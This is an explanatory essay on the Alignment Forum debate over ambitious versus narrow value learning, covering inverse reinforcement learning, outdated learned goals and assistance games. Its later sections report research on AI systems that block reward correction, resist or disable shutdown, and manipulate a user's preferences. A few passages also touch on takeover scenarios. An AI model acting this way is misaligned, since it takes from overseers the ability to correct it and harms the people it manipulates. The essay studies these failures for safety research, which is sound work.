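# The comment debate on Paul Christiano's "Ambitious vs. narrow value learning"

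## What Christiano's post claims and what "narrow" means

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour, statements or feedback, instead of being given goals that its designers wrote in advance. Researchers disagree about how much such a system should try to learn. Ambitious value learning aims to learn a person's deepest values well enough to judge futures that nobody has yet imagined, while narrow value learning aims to learn only what the person is trying to get done in the near term. In October 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared the two in a short essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, and argued that his colleagues underrated the narrow approach. In January 2019 Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, republished the essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. In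 the comments Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor to the site, asked whether narrow value learning is well defined, safe or sufficient, and Shah answered most of his points.

### Learning what people want

In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah gives the usual reason for learning goals from data instead of writing them by hand. Even small errors in a hand-written goal can lead a capable system to bad results, and people are unlikely to avoid such errors just by thinking hard. But machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number.

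The technique closest to this idea is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, and the system searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the observations seldom identify the right one. For example, a man who walks to the same café every morning may want the coffee, the walk or the owner's company.

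Some of this ambiguity comes from the difference between ends and means. Terminal values are things a person wants for their own sake, and instrumental values are things she wants because they serve something else, as money does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant can't tell why from her choice alone. If she likes vegetables better, it should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

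In the mathematical version, a state's reward measures how good it is in itself. Its value measures how much reward, relative to the long-run average, someone who acts optimally can expect from that state onwards. An hour in the dentist's chair has a low reward but a high value. People consider both when they choose, but a common reward-learning method, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, assumes that a person choosing between two short stretches of behaviour compares only the rewards collected along the way. A system built on that assumption can wrongly infer that sitting in the dentist's chair is good in itself.

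### The two ends of the spectrum

Christiano published his essay on 4 October 2015. Shah later included it in *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts by himself and others on whether value learning can work. The first part of the sequence covers the ambitious aim. Shah said early on that he would argue, partly through other people's posts, that this aim is difficult and probably the wrong one. The second part reconsiders whether an AI needs a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes to maximise). Shah then turned to the narrow aim on 10 January 2019 with *What is narrow value learning?*, and Christiano's essay followed within five days, so readers following the sequence had already read several posts arguing against the ambitious aim.

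The essay begins with someone who wants to build an AI that learns what he wants and helps him get it. Christiano describes two extreme interpretations of this, with a spectrum between them. At the ambitious end, the AI learns the person's preferences about the very long term. It could keep pursuing his goals if he died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. Over months and years it might act quite differently from how he would have, because it has judged that other steps serve his real aims better.

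At the narrow end, the AI learns that its user wants to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or that he is trying to fix a particular bug without creating new ones. It does not replace his short-term goals with others that might better serve his deeper values, though it may help him correct errors that he would recognise as mistakes. Christiano thought that researchers interested in AI safety for its own sake mostly meant the ambitious interpretation, while more practically minded researchers meant the narrow one.

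Christiano thinks ambitious value learning is very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, or which activities they really want to pursue and which they merely enjoy in the moment. He suspects that in many such cases no single thing counts as "what I want". The AI would also have to extend whatever it found to unfamiliar questions about which creatures matter, what to do with unforeseen technologies, and population ethics, which compares futures containing different numbers of people.

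It is also unclear whether unlimited computing power would help. Shah considered a learner with unlimited computation and data that could even place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories, and observe what she does. Such a learner could predict her perfectly and still be unable to do better than she does. To do better, it must separate what she wants from the errors she makes in pursuing it. That requires a model of human error, and if that model is wrong, the learner will infer the wrong values.

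One commenter doubted that even these observations would be consistent with each other, since someone who had lived a different life may be a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is today and adding the simulated experiences to her real memories. But he granted that if values depend so heavily on experience, the problem applies to any AI that maximises a utility function, however it acquired that function.

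The narrow aim looks more tractable to Christiano, and it fits problems that engineers already have. Where a person's preferences are vague or contradictory, the system only needs to do as well as a human would, plus make any changes people would reliably accept as improvements. But he also raises the serious objection that a sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than any human, and people will eventually want to use them. An assistant that only corrects recognisable mistakes would leave most of that ability unused.

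### Christiano's defence of the narrow aim

Christiano gives three arguments that the narrow aim can achieve more than this doubt suggests. The first is that people have clear instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in effective control of their AI systems, which an AI could pursue with all its ingenuity. The second is that an AI that cannot infer people's preferences about the distant future might still know enough to help them make fewer errors when they deliberate about what they want.

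His remaining argument, which he makes in only a few lines, is bootstrapping. People working with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so an AI that simply helps them with their short-term goals may be enough. For example, a woman planning a hospital might ask one assistant to forecast patient numbers, another to find faults in the floor plan, and a third to check the second one's work. Each job takes days and has a result she can judge, and no assistant needs a theory of what she values in life. The finished plan could still be far better than anything she would have produced alone. She would get there by using her own judgement to combine many pieces of narrow help, without ambitious value learning.

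Christiano had worked out a more exact version in December 2014, for what he calls approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly, so it works best with a very smart overseer, which is hard to find. He answers that a weaker mind can oversee a slightly stronger one if it has much longer to think. That stronger mind can then oversee an even stronger one, and so on, until technology rather than the overseer sets the limit.

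Christiano calls the human overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. When Arthur proposes an action, the system predicts how Hugh would rate it if asked. Hugh may consult a second Arthur before answering. He oversees that Arthur too, and may consult a third to do so. This definition contains an endless regress, but nobody has to carry it out. The system sometimes asks the real Hugh for a rating and trains a model on his answers. Arthur's advice is of little use at first, but as he improves, he and Hugh produce better ratings for the next round of training.

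This answers the doubt about superhuman plans only conditionally. Christiano writes that help with short-term goals "may be all that is needed". For the process to work, large questions must break down into parts that a person with assistance can judge, and each round must preserve that person's intentions. Since Hugh rates actions with Arthur's advice, a flaw in the advice can affect the ratings Arthur then learns from. Christiano closes by saying that he expects effective narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly simpler to control, but that researchers did not yet understand the connection very well.

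### A second definition

Shah uses "narrow value learning" in a slightly different sense, to mean producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. His definition is about how the system behaves in that domain, whereas Christiano's is about the subgoals and instrumental values the system learns.

The simplest case under Shah's definition is imitation learning, in which the AI copies its supervisor, so it can do no better than she does. A system that learns from her preferences about behaviour can surpass her, because she can often recognise good performance that she could not achieve herself. Shah also counts most inverse reinforcement learning as narrow. Early algorithms tried to match a demonstration rather than exceed it, and the few later ones that try to generalise beyond their training conditions aim to do so only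 slightly.

The day before Shah expected to republish Christiano's essay, a commenter warned that readers would confuse Shah's and Christiano's definitions of "narrow". The commenter gave two examples: behavioural cloning, in which a machine copies a demonstrator's actions, and the approval-directed agent. The commenter thought both fit Shah's definition, because they can behave well in a limited domain, but not Christiano's, because a system can copy actions or seek approval without learning anybody's instrumental goals. Shah agreed about his own definition but was unsure about Christiano's. He replied that a sufficiently good cloner or approval-directed agent would have to learn instrumental goals and values to work well. He had reused the term on purpose because he believed both definitions described the same thing.

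Christiano's text slightly favours the commenter. He says his arguments for the narrow approach mostly resemble the reasons approval-directed agents or direct mimicry might work, which would be an odd comparison if those systems were themselves examples of narrow value learning.

Another comment under Shah's post points out a practical difference between copying an action and inferring its purpose. Suppose a cook makes omelettes on half of all mornings and soufflés on the other half, and a machine watching him can work out how to make an omelette but not a soufflé. A machine that only copies him makes an omelette half the time and a mess the other half. A machine that uses inverse reinforcement learning infers that omelettes must be acceptable, since the cook makes them, and makes only omelettes. Shah's reply is convincing for very capable imitators, which could hardly copy the cook without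 some grasp of his purposes, even if no part of the program represents them explicitly. For weak imitators, the two definitions give different results.

They also differ at the other end of the scale. Shah ranks narrow learners by the range of situations in which they behave sensibly. A program that learns which food someone likes has a tiny range, while one that works out a person's life goals and helps her achieve them, in the short and long term, has a very large one. A learner whose range included every possible situation would look much like an ambitious value learner.

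Shah equates the most general narrow learner with ambitious value learning plus some practical method of producing the right behaviour, such as deep reinforcement learning. He defines ambitious value learning as a way to specify that behaviour, typically through a utility function learned from people, and leaves aside whether any machine could act on it. The specification alone would not stop a real system from acting before it had finished learning, or from relying on a utility function that was no longer valid in new conditions. The most general narrow learner must avoid these failures because Shah judges it by its actual behaviour.

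Christiano's version of narrow value learning does not become ambitious in this way. An AI could help its user gather resources and keep control of her machines in every situation it met, and still have learned only her instrumental goals.

Under another of Christiano's posts in the sequence, a reader asked whether "goal inference" and ambitious value learning were the same thing. Christiano replied that they were, and that the "ambitious" part is the attempt to do much better than humans. This does not quite separate ambitious from narrow value learning either, since a system that learns from a supervisor's preferences can outperform her and still count as narrow in Shah's sense. But such a system cannot rely on her judgement when she could not tell a better result from a worse one, and ambitious value learning is meant for those cases.

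A commenter on Shah's next post tried to clarify the terms with a two-by-two table, though he didn't fill in the cells. He had understood from Christiano's essay that the distinction was about scope, but Shah now seemed to tie it to how much feedback a system needs. The commenter proposed treating these as separate questions: whether the AI tries to learn all of a person's values or only some instrumental ones, and whether it depends on feedback.

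| | With continuing feedback | Without continuing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **All of a person's values** | An AI that keeps revising its account of her long-term values as she answers its questions | Christiano's ambitious AI, which could rebuild civilisation after humanity had disappeared |
| **Some instrumental values** | An AI that helps her acquire resources and asks again as circumstances change | A scheduling assistant that trains once on her habits and then runs unattended |

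Shah answered that he had not meant to define the distinction by feedback. His point about the bottom right-hand cell was that a person's instrumental values change, so an AI that has learned only those values needs some feedback mechanism to keep it on track if it is to act on its own for a very long time, such as centuries.

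## What happens when learned goals go out of date

Wei Dai's first questions under Christiano's essay were about instrumental values that go out of date. He wrote that he would stop valuing US dollars if he could no longer buy things with them, and asked how a system that had learned to value dollars would find out that this had happened. Shah answered that by default it would not. He said people would have to work actively to keep the system doing what they wanted, and that he knew of no literature on how to do this.

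### The dollar example

Inverse reinforcement learning shows why this is the default. Suppose a system watches a woman earn dollars, save them and turn down trades that would cost her too many. The reward function that best explains her behaviour may give dollars a high reward without representing what she wanted them for. If the currency collapses, that function still gives each dollar the same reward. Marklund and colleagues constructed a simple case in which a system that confuses means with ends even slightly performs very badly by the person's true reward.

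New observations would correct the estimate eventually, at a speed that depends on the algorithm. If the system averages over everything it has seen, then after 1,000 days of ordinary trading, one day on which she refuses dollars moves the estimate about a thousandth of the way towards the new behaviour. If it always moves a tenth of the way towards the newest observation, it covers nine-tenths of the distance in about three weeks of refusals, but a single odd day also throws it off more. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses how well an algorithm with a constant step size of this kind tracks a reward that jumps at random. The algorithm can track the reward because the agents it observes are already responding to the change. It couldn't do this with a user who is asleep or hasn't heard the news, because their behaviour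 wouldn't yet reflect the change.

Old data can also do harm. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of systems that adapt to recent experience without retraining, warns that behaviour that was optimal before the reward changed can be misleading afterwards, especially for models trained to imitate successful histories. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that the AI itself may alter the environment in ways that make an inferred reward function stop applying. For example, an assistant that automates most of someone's job changes what her professional licence is worth to her.

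Dai also asked how narrow value learning would work mathematically. Shah listed existing techniques: inverse reinforcement learning, learning from people's preferences, and inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer meant. Dai had hoped for something more general, a mathematical theory of instrumental value learning that practical algorithms could approximate better over time. Probability theory does this for prediction by defining the ideal answer, so researchers can say what a better algorithm would do better.

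Shah knew of no such theory, but he said he would like to analyse a variant of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in which the human's reward changes over time for outside reasons. In CIRL, a human and an AI share a utility function that only the human knows, and which the AI must learn by watching and interacting with her. Researchers have since renamed these models "assistance games", as *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains. Shah called his variant "clearly an incorrect model" because it breaks down once the AI can predict how the human's reward will change, but he still expected to learn something from it.

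### Acting while the user sleeps

If new data is the remedy, either the user or the AI has to notice that the AI needs it. Dai asked whether the user would have to foresee that a devaluation might lead the AI to sell all her other possessions for dollars, and retrain it in time. Dai also asked whether the AI could instead tell when to ask her and, if so, what it would do while she was asleep.

Shah hoped the AI could work out when it needed more data. Until then, it could carry on as before. He pictured priorities shifting slightly, rather than a sudden change that made the old reward catastrophic. The AI would have to catch up eventually, or its errors would compound, but it wouldn't have to do so at once.

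That is reasonable for someone whose taste in food is changing, but it doesn't answer Dai's example, because pursuing an old goal can require a drastic new action. After a devaluation, buyers offer far more dollars for a house than they did the week before. A system that still values each dollar at the old rate would rate this as the best offer so far and sell the house.

As a second safeguard, Shah wrote that the AI preserves option value where it is unsure, keeping choices open until more is known. He hoped this behavior would arise from trying to help the human, without designers having to program it explicitly.

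Dai took this to mean that the AI would learn option value as one more instrumental value, and he doubted that it could. Option value looks simple to people because they know their terminal goals and can work out which choices matter. He compared it to a big multiplication table, which is simple for anyone who understands multiplication but complicated for someone who has memorized it as a list of brute facts and can't work out the next entry. Similarly, a narrow learner might pick up that its user keeps some savings and avoids signing long leases, but not know which options to protect in a situation she has never faced.

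Shah clarified that he meant that keeping someone's options open is robustly good when you are trying to help them and don't know what they want. He gave no numbers, but a small calculation shows why nobody has to teach this as a separate value. Suppose the user wants A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Waiting until she wakes to ask her reduces the value of the outcome by *c*.

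- Acting now, on A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Waiting and asking: 10 − *c*

Waiting is better whenever *c* is below 4. But if a deadline passes before she wakes, waiting yields nothing, while acting still yields 6 on average. Shah himself noted that with a short enough time horizon, it could be better to bet on the most likely goal.

Dai objected that the AI has no intuitive notion of helping someone, only the algorithm its designers gave it. Shah agreed that "help" was shorthand for optimising the person's goals as narrow value learning determines them. The learner must therefore supply every number in the calculation, starting with the probabilities. If it gives A probability *p*, waiting is better only when *c* is below 10 × (1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.99, *c* must be below 0.1. A system that has observed three years of careful saving will give dollars a probability of at least 0.99, so it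 won't wait on the one morning when it should.

The learner also needs to know how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the wrong choice loses 100 instead of earning 0. With the same 0.99 probability of choosing correctly, acting now is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so waiting is worthwhile if it loses no more than 1.1, eleven times the previous limit. But a learner that has never seen anyone exchange a house for worthless money has no observations to estimate that loss from. It would have to infer the loss from what the house and the money are for, which is the knowledge of ends that Dai thought a narrow learner would lack.

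Shah's reply answers the multiplication-table objection as Dai first put it, since option value need not be among the things the AI learns. But it leaves open whether a narrow learner will be uncertain about the right things. Shah called his remarks speculation and said the answer depended strongly on how the narrow value learning worked. He thought it plausible that a learner with long-term instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources to influence the future, would keep its options open when it was unsure about those goals.

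### The incentive to stop the updates

All of this assumes that the AI accepts the correction. In the next post of his sequence, Shah warned that a system which maximises its current estimate of the reward may score higher by that estimate if it disables the process that updates the estimate. Suppose the estimate gives 10 points per day spent on A and none for B, and the user is going to correct it to B tomorrow. By its current estimate, the system earns 10 points if it accepts the correction and 1,000 if it blocks the correction and works on A for 100 days.

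A commenter replied that this depends on the implementation and suggested three ways around the problem. Designers could build the system's model of the world so that human feedback comes from a separate realm that no physical action can affect. They could make people's disapproval of tampering outweigh anything the system might gain by it. Or they could weight each reward by how certain the system is that it is correct, so that the system has a reason to keep learning. The commenter added that, for the first two, it matters whether the system thinks people's approval depends on the state of their brains. Ideally, the system would expect people to keep disapproving of an action even after it had rewired their brains to approve. Shah said he had been imagining the default implementation. He said the second idea was new to him and seemed promising, and he agreed that uncertainty can help.

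*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) formalises the concern as two conditions. A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to optimise. It is uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the reverse holds when the set of possible environments is large enough. Preferences that the agent can change do not easily meet the second condition, because the fact to be learned depends partly on what the agent does.

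Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to protect the update process only while it expects to learn something from the update. In the calculation above, the user's answer was worth up to 4 points. Once the AI is sure that she wants A, the answer is worth nothing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an exchange on this point between Stuart Russell, who leads a Berkeley research centre that develops assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such proposals. Yudkowsky argued that the AI will stop deferring when it no longer expects further evidence to resolve its remaining uncertainty. Because it can foresee that moment, it has a reason to resist shutdown before then, gather what evidence it can and act on its own conclusions. Russell answered that a well-designed AI starts with a broad range of hypotheses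 about what people want, and acts cautiously and asks permission while it narrows them down. He argued that it would become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. Alexander thought they disagreed about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wants that could no longer be corrected.

Dai's dollar example is a concrete case of such a model. An AI that treats its user's goals as permanent can run out of useful questions, and then it has no reason to listen when the goals change. If it expects them to change, new evidence about them always has some value, which is a good argument for the variant of CIRL that Shah wanted to study.

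Even then, the AI may not wait for the user to decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI that can act at once and disable its off-switch, shut itself down, or let a human decide. The AI and the human each see only part of the situation. The AI may have an incentive to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome. It always defers to a human who knows more than it does and never to one who knows less. A user who slept through the collapse of the dollar would know less than the AI.

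### Formal work on changing preferences

Much of the recent progress on assistance games concerns goals that are hidden but fixed. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the player can see the house plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. Working alone, a simulated player placed or broke 200 blocks on average and completed about 71% of the house. With the assistant, it placed or broke 158 and completed about 80%. The assistant also reduced the number of actions real people needed, and it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. But the plan stays the same throughout each game, so a correction only reveals what the player wanted all along.

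In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identified a class of assistance games in which the human can reveal her goal in a single step. When several actions would advance the task equally well, she picks the one that reveals her goal. If her goal changed halfway through, she would have to signal the new one.

*ColorGrid* (2025) lets the goal change during the task. A leader and a follower move around a grid collecting blocks of three colours. One colour earns a point, and the other two lose one. Only the leader is given the rewarded colour, which switches with a probability of about 2% at each step. The experimenters trained followers with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When collecting blocks at random lost points on average, the follower learned to avoid all blocks. When they raised the reward so that random collecting gained points, it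 collected every block. It learned to prefer the rewarded colour only when random collecting neither gained nor lost points on average, and even then a hand-written program that copied the leader's last choice did much better. The changing goal was not the main obstacle, since scores barely differed when the experimenters varied how often the colour switched, and were no better when it never switched.

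*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which came seven years after the comment thread, is the closest thing to the model Shah wanted. It studies a game of *T* rounds in which the human's preference may differ from one round to the next. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action, responds, and then learns what reward the two of them received. The whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the players cannot affect it.

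The benchmark is the best fixed pair of strategies chosen with hindsight, one for how the human acts on each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each action. Over *T* rounds, the algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the benchmark's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code in advance, the total shortfall grows only as the square root of *T*. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 63% unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

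The guarantee fails when preferences can react to earlier rounds. In one example, there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and the pair scores a point when the assistant guesses the preference correctly. With hindsight, some fixed code would have been right in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But an opponent who knows the history can always choose a preference that the pair will convey with probability at most one-half. On average, the pair therefore scores at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed code, however long they play. This is a worst case, since real people don't choose their preferences to defeat their assistants, but it means the guarantee doesn't cover preferences that respond to what the AI does.

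The model also leaves out the delayed feedback and lasting consequences that made the dollar example dangerous. The assistant sees the reward after every round, so it learns of a bad choice almost immediately, and no round affects the next. If it sold a house for worthless money, the house would be unsold again in the next round, so there would be no options to preserve.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already covered the case that Shah's variant leaves out, in which the AI can change what people want. Its model treats the person's state of mind as part of the situation, and each state of mind has its own reward function. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of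 the ratings he gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

A system that uses only Bob's initial ratings leaves him alone in this case, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. Asking him again periodically may not help, because once the system has locked in his preferences, he may sincerely ask for more of the same. That weakens Shah's hope that an AI can stay on track by collecting new data, since the data may reflect the AI's own influence. Shorter planning horizons rule out slow manipulation but still allow clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later.

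Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an aligned AI should optimise for someone whose preferences change. Each definition either leaves room for influence the person might not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI. In Bob's case, this rule would not let the AI take any action.

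## Can an AI serve people's means without knowing their ends?

Christiano's argument from instrumental goals partly addresses the problem of changing preferences, because people keep these goals through most changes of mind. A woman who loses her faith or gives up her career will probably still want savings and control over her machines. Dai doubted that an AI could serve even these goals in new circumstances without knowing what ends they served.

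### The argument from instrumental goals

Christiano's examples of clear instrumental goals include resources, control, and a better understanding of the world and of one's own wishes. He suggested that an AI that learned robust versions of these goals would not necessarily be at a significant disadvantage against competitors, and that whatever it acquired would stay under meaningful human control. If this holds, people can postpone the hard questions about the distant future and still have the resources to act on their answers.

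The claim that people want similar things is hard to dispute when each goal is considered separately. A monk and a casino owner disagree about most things, but both want their roofs repaired and their accounts in order. People agree less when these goals compete. Suppose an AI could double a company's income if managers stopped reviewing the AI's trades. The managers want both income and control, but how much control they should give up depends on what they want the money for.

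The claim about competition depends on how often the AI has to stop and ask. If it waits a day for approval while a rival's system acts in seconds, it will lose business. It can avoid most of these delays only if it has learned its user's goals well enough to act correctly without asking.

Christiano accepted that the AI would need a robust version of a concept like "meaningful control", but he thought it could avoid questions on which people's intuitions conflict. He also thought it wouldn't have to cope with situations radically unlike its training, because it could keep gathering data and asking its users as conditions changed. This argument doesn't cover the decisions the AI must make between updates.

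### A price list or a general concept

Dai pointed out that an AI could learn the goal of acquiring resources in two ways. It could learn a list of the resources its user values and how much utility a gram of each provides in the circumstances it has seen. Dai thought this would be relatively easy to learn but wouldn't generalise well. Or it could learn "resources" as a general concept, and so work out what counts as a resource in a new environment and how to trade one against another as conditions change. He thought this would be very useful, but he wasn't sure it was a realistic hope.

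For example, suppose a town's purchasing system has learned from ordinary years that a litre of petrol is worth 500 litres of tap water. An earthquake then breaks the water mains. At that rate, trading 400 litres of the remaining water for a litre of petrol still counts as a gain. Someone who knows that people need water to live would refuse the trade, even if she had never seen an earthquake.

An AI needs to know a person's ends to work out what her resources are worth to her in a new situation. Let *V*(*x*, *s*) be the most that she can achieve, by her own terminal values, with resources *x* in situation *s*. A small extra amount of resource *i* is worth ∂*V*/∂*x*ᵢ to her, and the right exchange rate between two resources is the ratio of these derivatives. A price list records that ratio for situations that have already occurred. To calculate it for a new one, the AI needs to know what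 the resources can do there and what the person ultimately wants. It can learn what the resources can do from physics and engineering, but it can't learn what she wants that way.

How much an AI needs to know about a user's ends varies from case to case. After an earthquake, it is enough to know that people want to stay alive. An AI investing for a future in which people settle other planets would need to know more if it had to choose between habitable land and computing hardware. A user who hopes for many human families would want the land, while one who hopes for digital minds would want the hardware. The two users might have behaved identically so far, and asking them would help only if they had already made up their minds.

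Dai asked whether an AI could work out the relative values of resources in a novel situation without "at least" a rough idea of what people would use them for. His objection implies that the AI needs some knowledge of people's ends, but it doesn't show that the AI needs a finished theory of them.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, studies the general problem under the name "concept extrapolation", which he discussed in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022). The aim is to extend concepts sensibly to new situations. For example, an AI must revise its concept of "mass" when it learns special relativity, and physics can settle how. When the AI meets a new combination of sausage and bread, only people can settle whether it counts as a "hot dog". "Resource" depends on both, since physics determines what a material can do and people's wants determine what that is worth.

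### What Shah conceded

Dai asked Shah which kind of learning he meant. Shah said it was closer to the general concept, and that he found it reasonable to imagine narrow value learners with roughly human abilities. Dai was much more sceptical, arguing that people can infer each other's instrumental goals because they already have a fairly good idea of each other's terminal values.

Dai had also asked why a system that could learn long-term instrumental goals couldn't just learn terminal ones. Shah replied that trying to learn all of someone's terminal goals exactly seemed to raise philosophical difficulties. He knew some of his own long-term instrumental goals but didn't yet know his terminal ones. He didn't mind if the AI tried to learn them, as long as it took into account that he didn't know them yet.

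Dai then suggested a way to reconcile their views. Perhaps the AI would understand people's terminal values as well as another person does, but use that understanding only to work out their narrower goals. A human assistant similarly takes her boss's wider aims into account without trying to maximise them herself. On this reading, narrow value learning would be an explicit algorithm for corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and help people stay in control of it.

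Shah largely agreed. He expected the AI to know, for instance, that people don't want to die, probably want conscious experience to continue, and probably prefer happiness to suffering. But he thought it couldn't turn that knowledge into a function to maximise. He said he felt much better about Dai's description than about any other account of his position, though it still seemed slightly wrong in a way he couldn't identify.

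In Christiano's essay, the narrow AI differs from the ambitious one in what it learns, whereas in the version Shah accepted, both learn something about terminal values and differ in what they do with it. This change makes the narrow approach more plausible, because a rough knowledge of people's ends would prevent the mistake with the water, and the AI could still leave population ethics alone.

But the new version also needs something to stop the AI from acting on its knowledge of ends. An assistant who is sure that her boss would be happier in another job does not resign on his behalf. She may respect his right to decide, but she also has limited power and could lose her own job. A very capable AI might have no such limits, so its restraint would have to come from its design. Using value learning to find out what the user wants doesn't by itself provide that restraint.

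Armstrong has questioned whether narrow and ambitious value learning differ much. He argued that an AI that can make a cup of tea without doing damage must already know which side effects are acceptable, and that this takes so much knowledge of human preferences that little more would be needed to define full alignment. A commenter disagreed, imagining that Alice tells an assistant to help as much as he can, to be very sure to avoid anything she would find catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. The commenter thought the assistant could basically do this, but that turning Alice's preferences into a utility function that holds in every situation, however bizarre, would be very hard and much more dangerous to get wrong.

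He also thought an AI could form a decent concept of what most people find uncontroversial by watching a lot of video. Learning more complicated norms would take more video, but motivating the AI to follow them would be no harder.

Armstrong answered with a case in which the AI's actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either design would put the world in an unprecedented situation. The commenter would have the AI treat such actions as unacceptable by default and consult its supervisor. Another participant warned that a system searching for plans that pass a handwritten test of acceptability will find ones that violate criteria nobody wrote down. The cautious assistant is therefore an alternative to ambitious value learning, but only if it has time to ask and generates its plans in a way that doesn't exploit the test.

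### What success would look like

Dai also asked Shah for the "success story" of narrow value learning, meaning how it would contribute to a good future. He asked whether it was the same as the one for AI that follows human norms, and whether it was number 4 on a list of positive outcomes he cited. Shah answered that it was number 4 or 5, though it was not yet clear whether narrow value learning was enough for number 5. The list existed by early 2019, so these numbers do not refer to the better-known set of five stories that Dai published that September.

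In the same sequence, Shah had described his hope that people would use norm-following AI to make better decisions and develop better technology, while staying in charge of the overall course of the future. If they still wanted an AI that settles space on its own according to their values, they could first take time to work out what those values are. He didn't think norm-following was itself narrow value learning, but he expected similar techniques to be useful for both.

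Dai's *AI Safety Success Stories* compared five routes to a good outcome. In one, a Sovereign Singleton takes over the world and optimises it according to some specification of human values. In another, a Pivotal Tool performs one limited but decisive act and then waits for instructions. In a third, an Interim Quality-of-Life Improver provides benefits such as cures for diseases while governments restrain more dangerous AI. In a fourth, a Research Assistant helps a leading project extend its lead.

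The remaining story, the Corrigible Contender, is the closest to Christiano's argument. It describes a semi-autonomous AI that has no long-term preferences of its own and acts on its understanding of some people's short-term preferences. The AI competes with other AIs, including unaligned ones, for resources and eventually for influence over the future of the universe.

| Story | Autonomy | Difficulty of making it safe | Reliance on human safety | Capability lead needed | Can give up capability for safety | Needs strong global coordination | Controlled access |
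|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sovereign Singleton** | High | Very high | Low | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Pivotal Tool** | Low | Medium | High | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Corrigible Contender** | Medium | High | High | None | No | No | No |
| **Interim Quality-of-Life Improver** | Low | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Research Assistant** | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Some | No | Yes |

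"Human safety" here means how far people's own judgement can be trusted in unfamiliar conditions. The other columns show how much the argument about resources depends on the route. A Corrigible Contender has to trade in new kinds of resource against rivals that don't stop to consult people, and it can't give up capability for safety. It therefore needs the general concept that Dai doubted an AI could learn. A Quality-of-Life Improver could manage with something closer to a list of what each resource is worth, because governments would restrain its rivals and people could correct the list as they went.

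Dai believed he had got the idea of the Quality-of-Life Improver from Shah. Shah suggested it might have come from his own account of norm-following, but said he had not assumed strong global coordination. He thought such coordination might be unnecessary if such an AI could stay competitive, and essential if very powerful unaligned AI turned out to be easy to build.

A reader later suggested that Dai clarify whether the Contender's "short-term preferences" were people's actual preferences or the ones they would have on reflection. The AI would need to know more in the second case, because predicting what someone would want after reflection requires understanding some of her deeper aims.

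Shah also thought it plausible that the research would succeed indirectly. Researchers might learn which properties people want in AI systems, so that later systems would be better at narrow value learning even if nobody used their algorithms. When Dai asked for precedents, Shah said that a theorem about rational choice had probably made him more willing to take risks when donating to charity, though he doesn't literally calculate expected utilities. He also suggested that Einstein probably needed Newton's theory to develop relativity, even though Newton's theory was in some sense wrong.

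These cases show that a theory can be useful without being applied directly, but not that this one will be. Shah called his hopes fuzzy and intuitive. Dai told him he should have explained them when he introduced narrow value learning, and Shah agreed that they belonged in the sequence.

### Instructions or good values

Researchers have since considered a similar choice for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities or better. Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, argued that this AGI's central goal should be to follow instructions. It would learn what people mean by what they say, and check with them before major steps.

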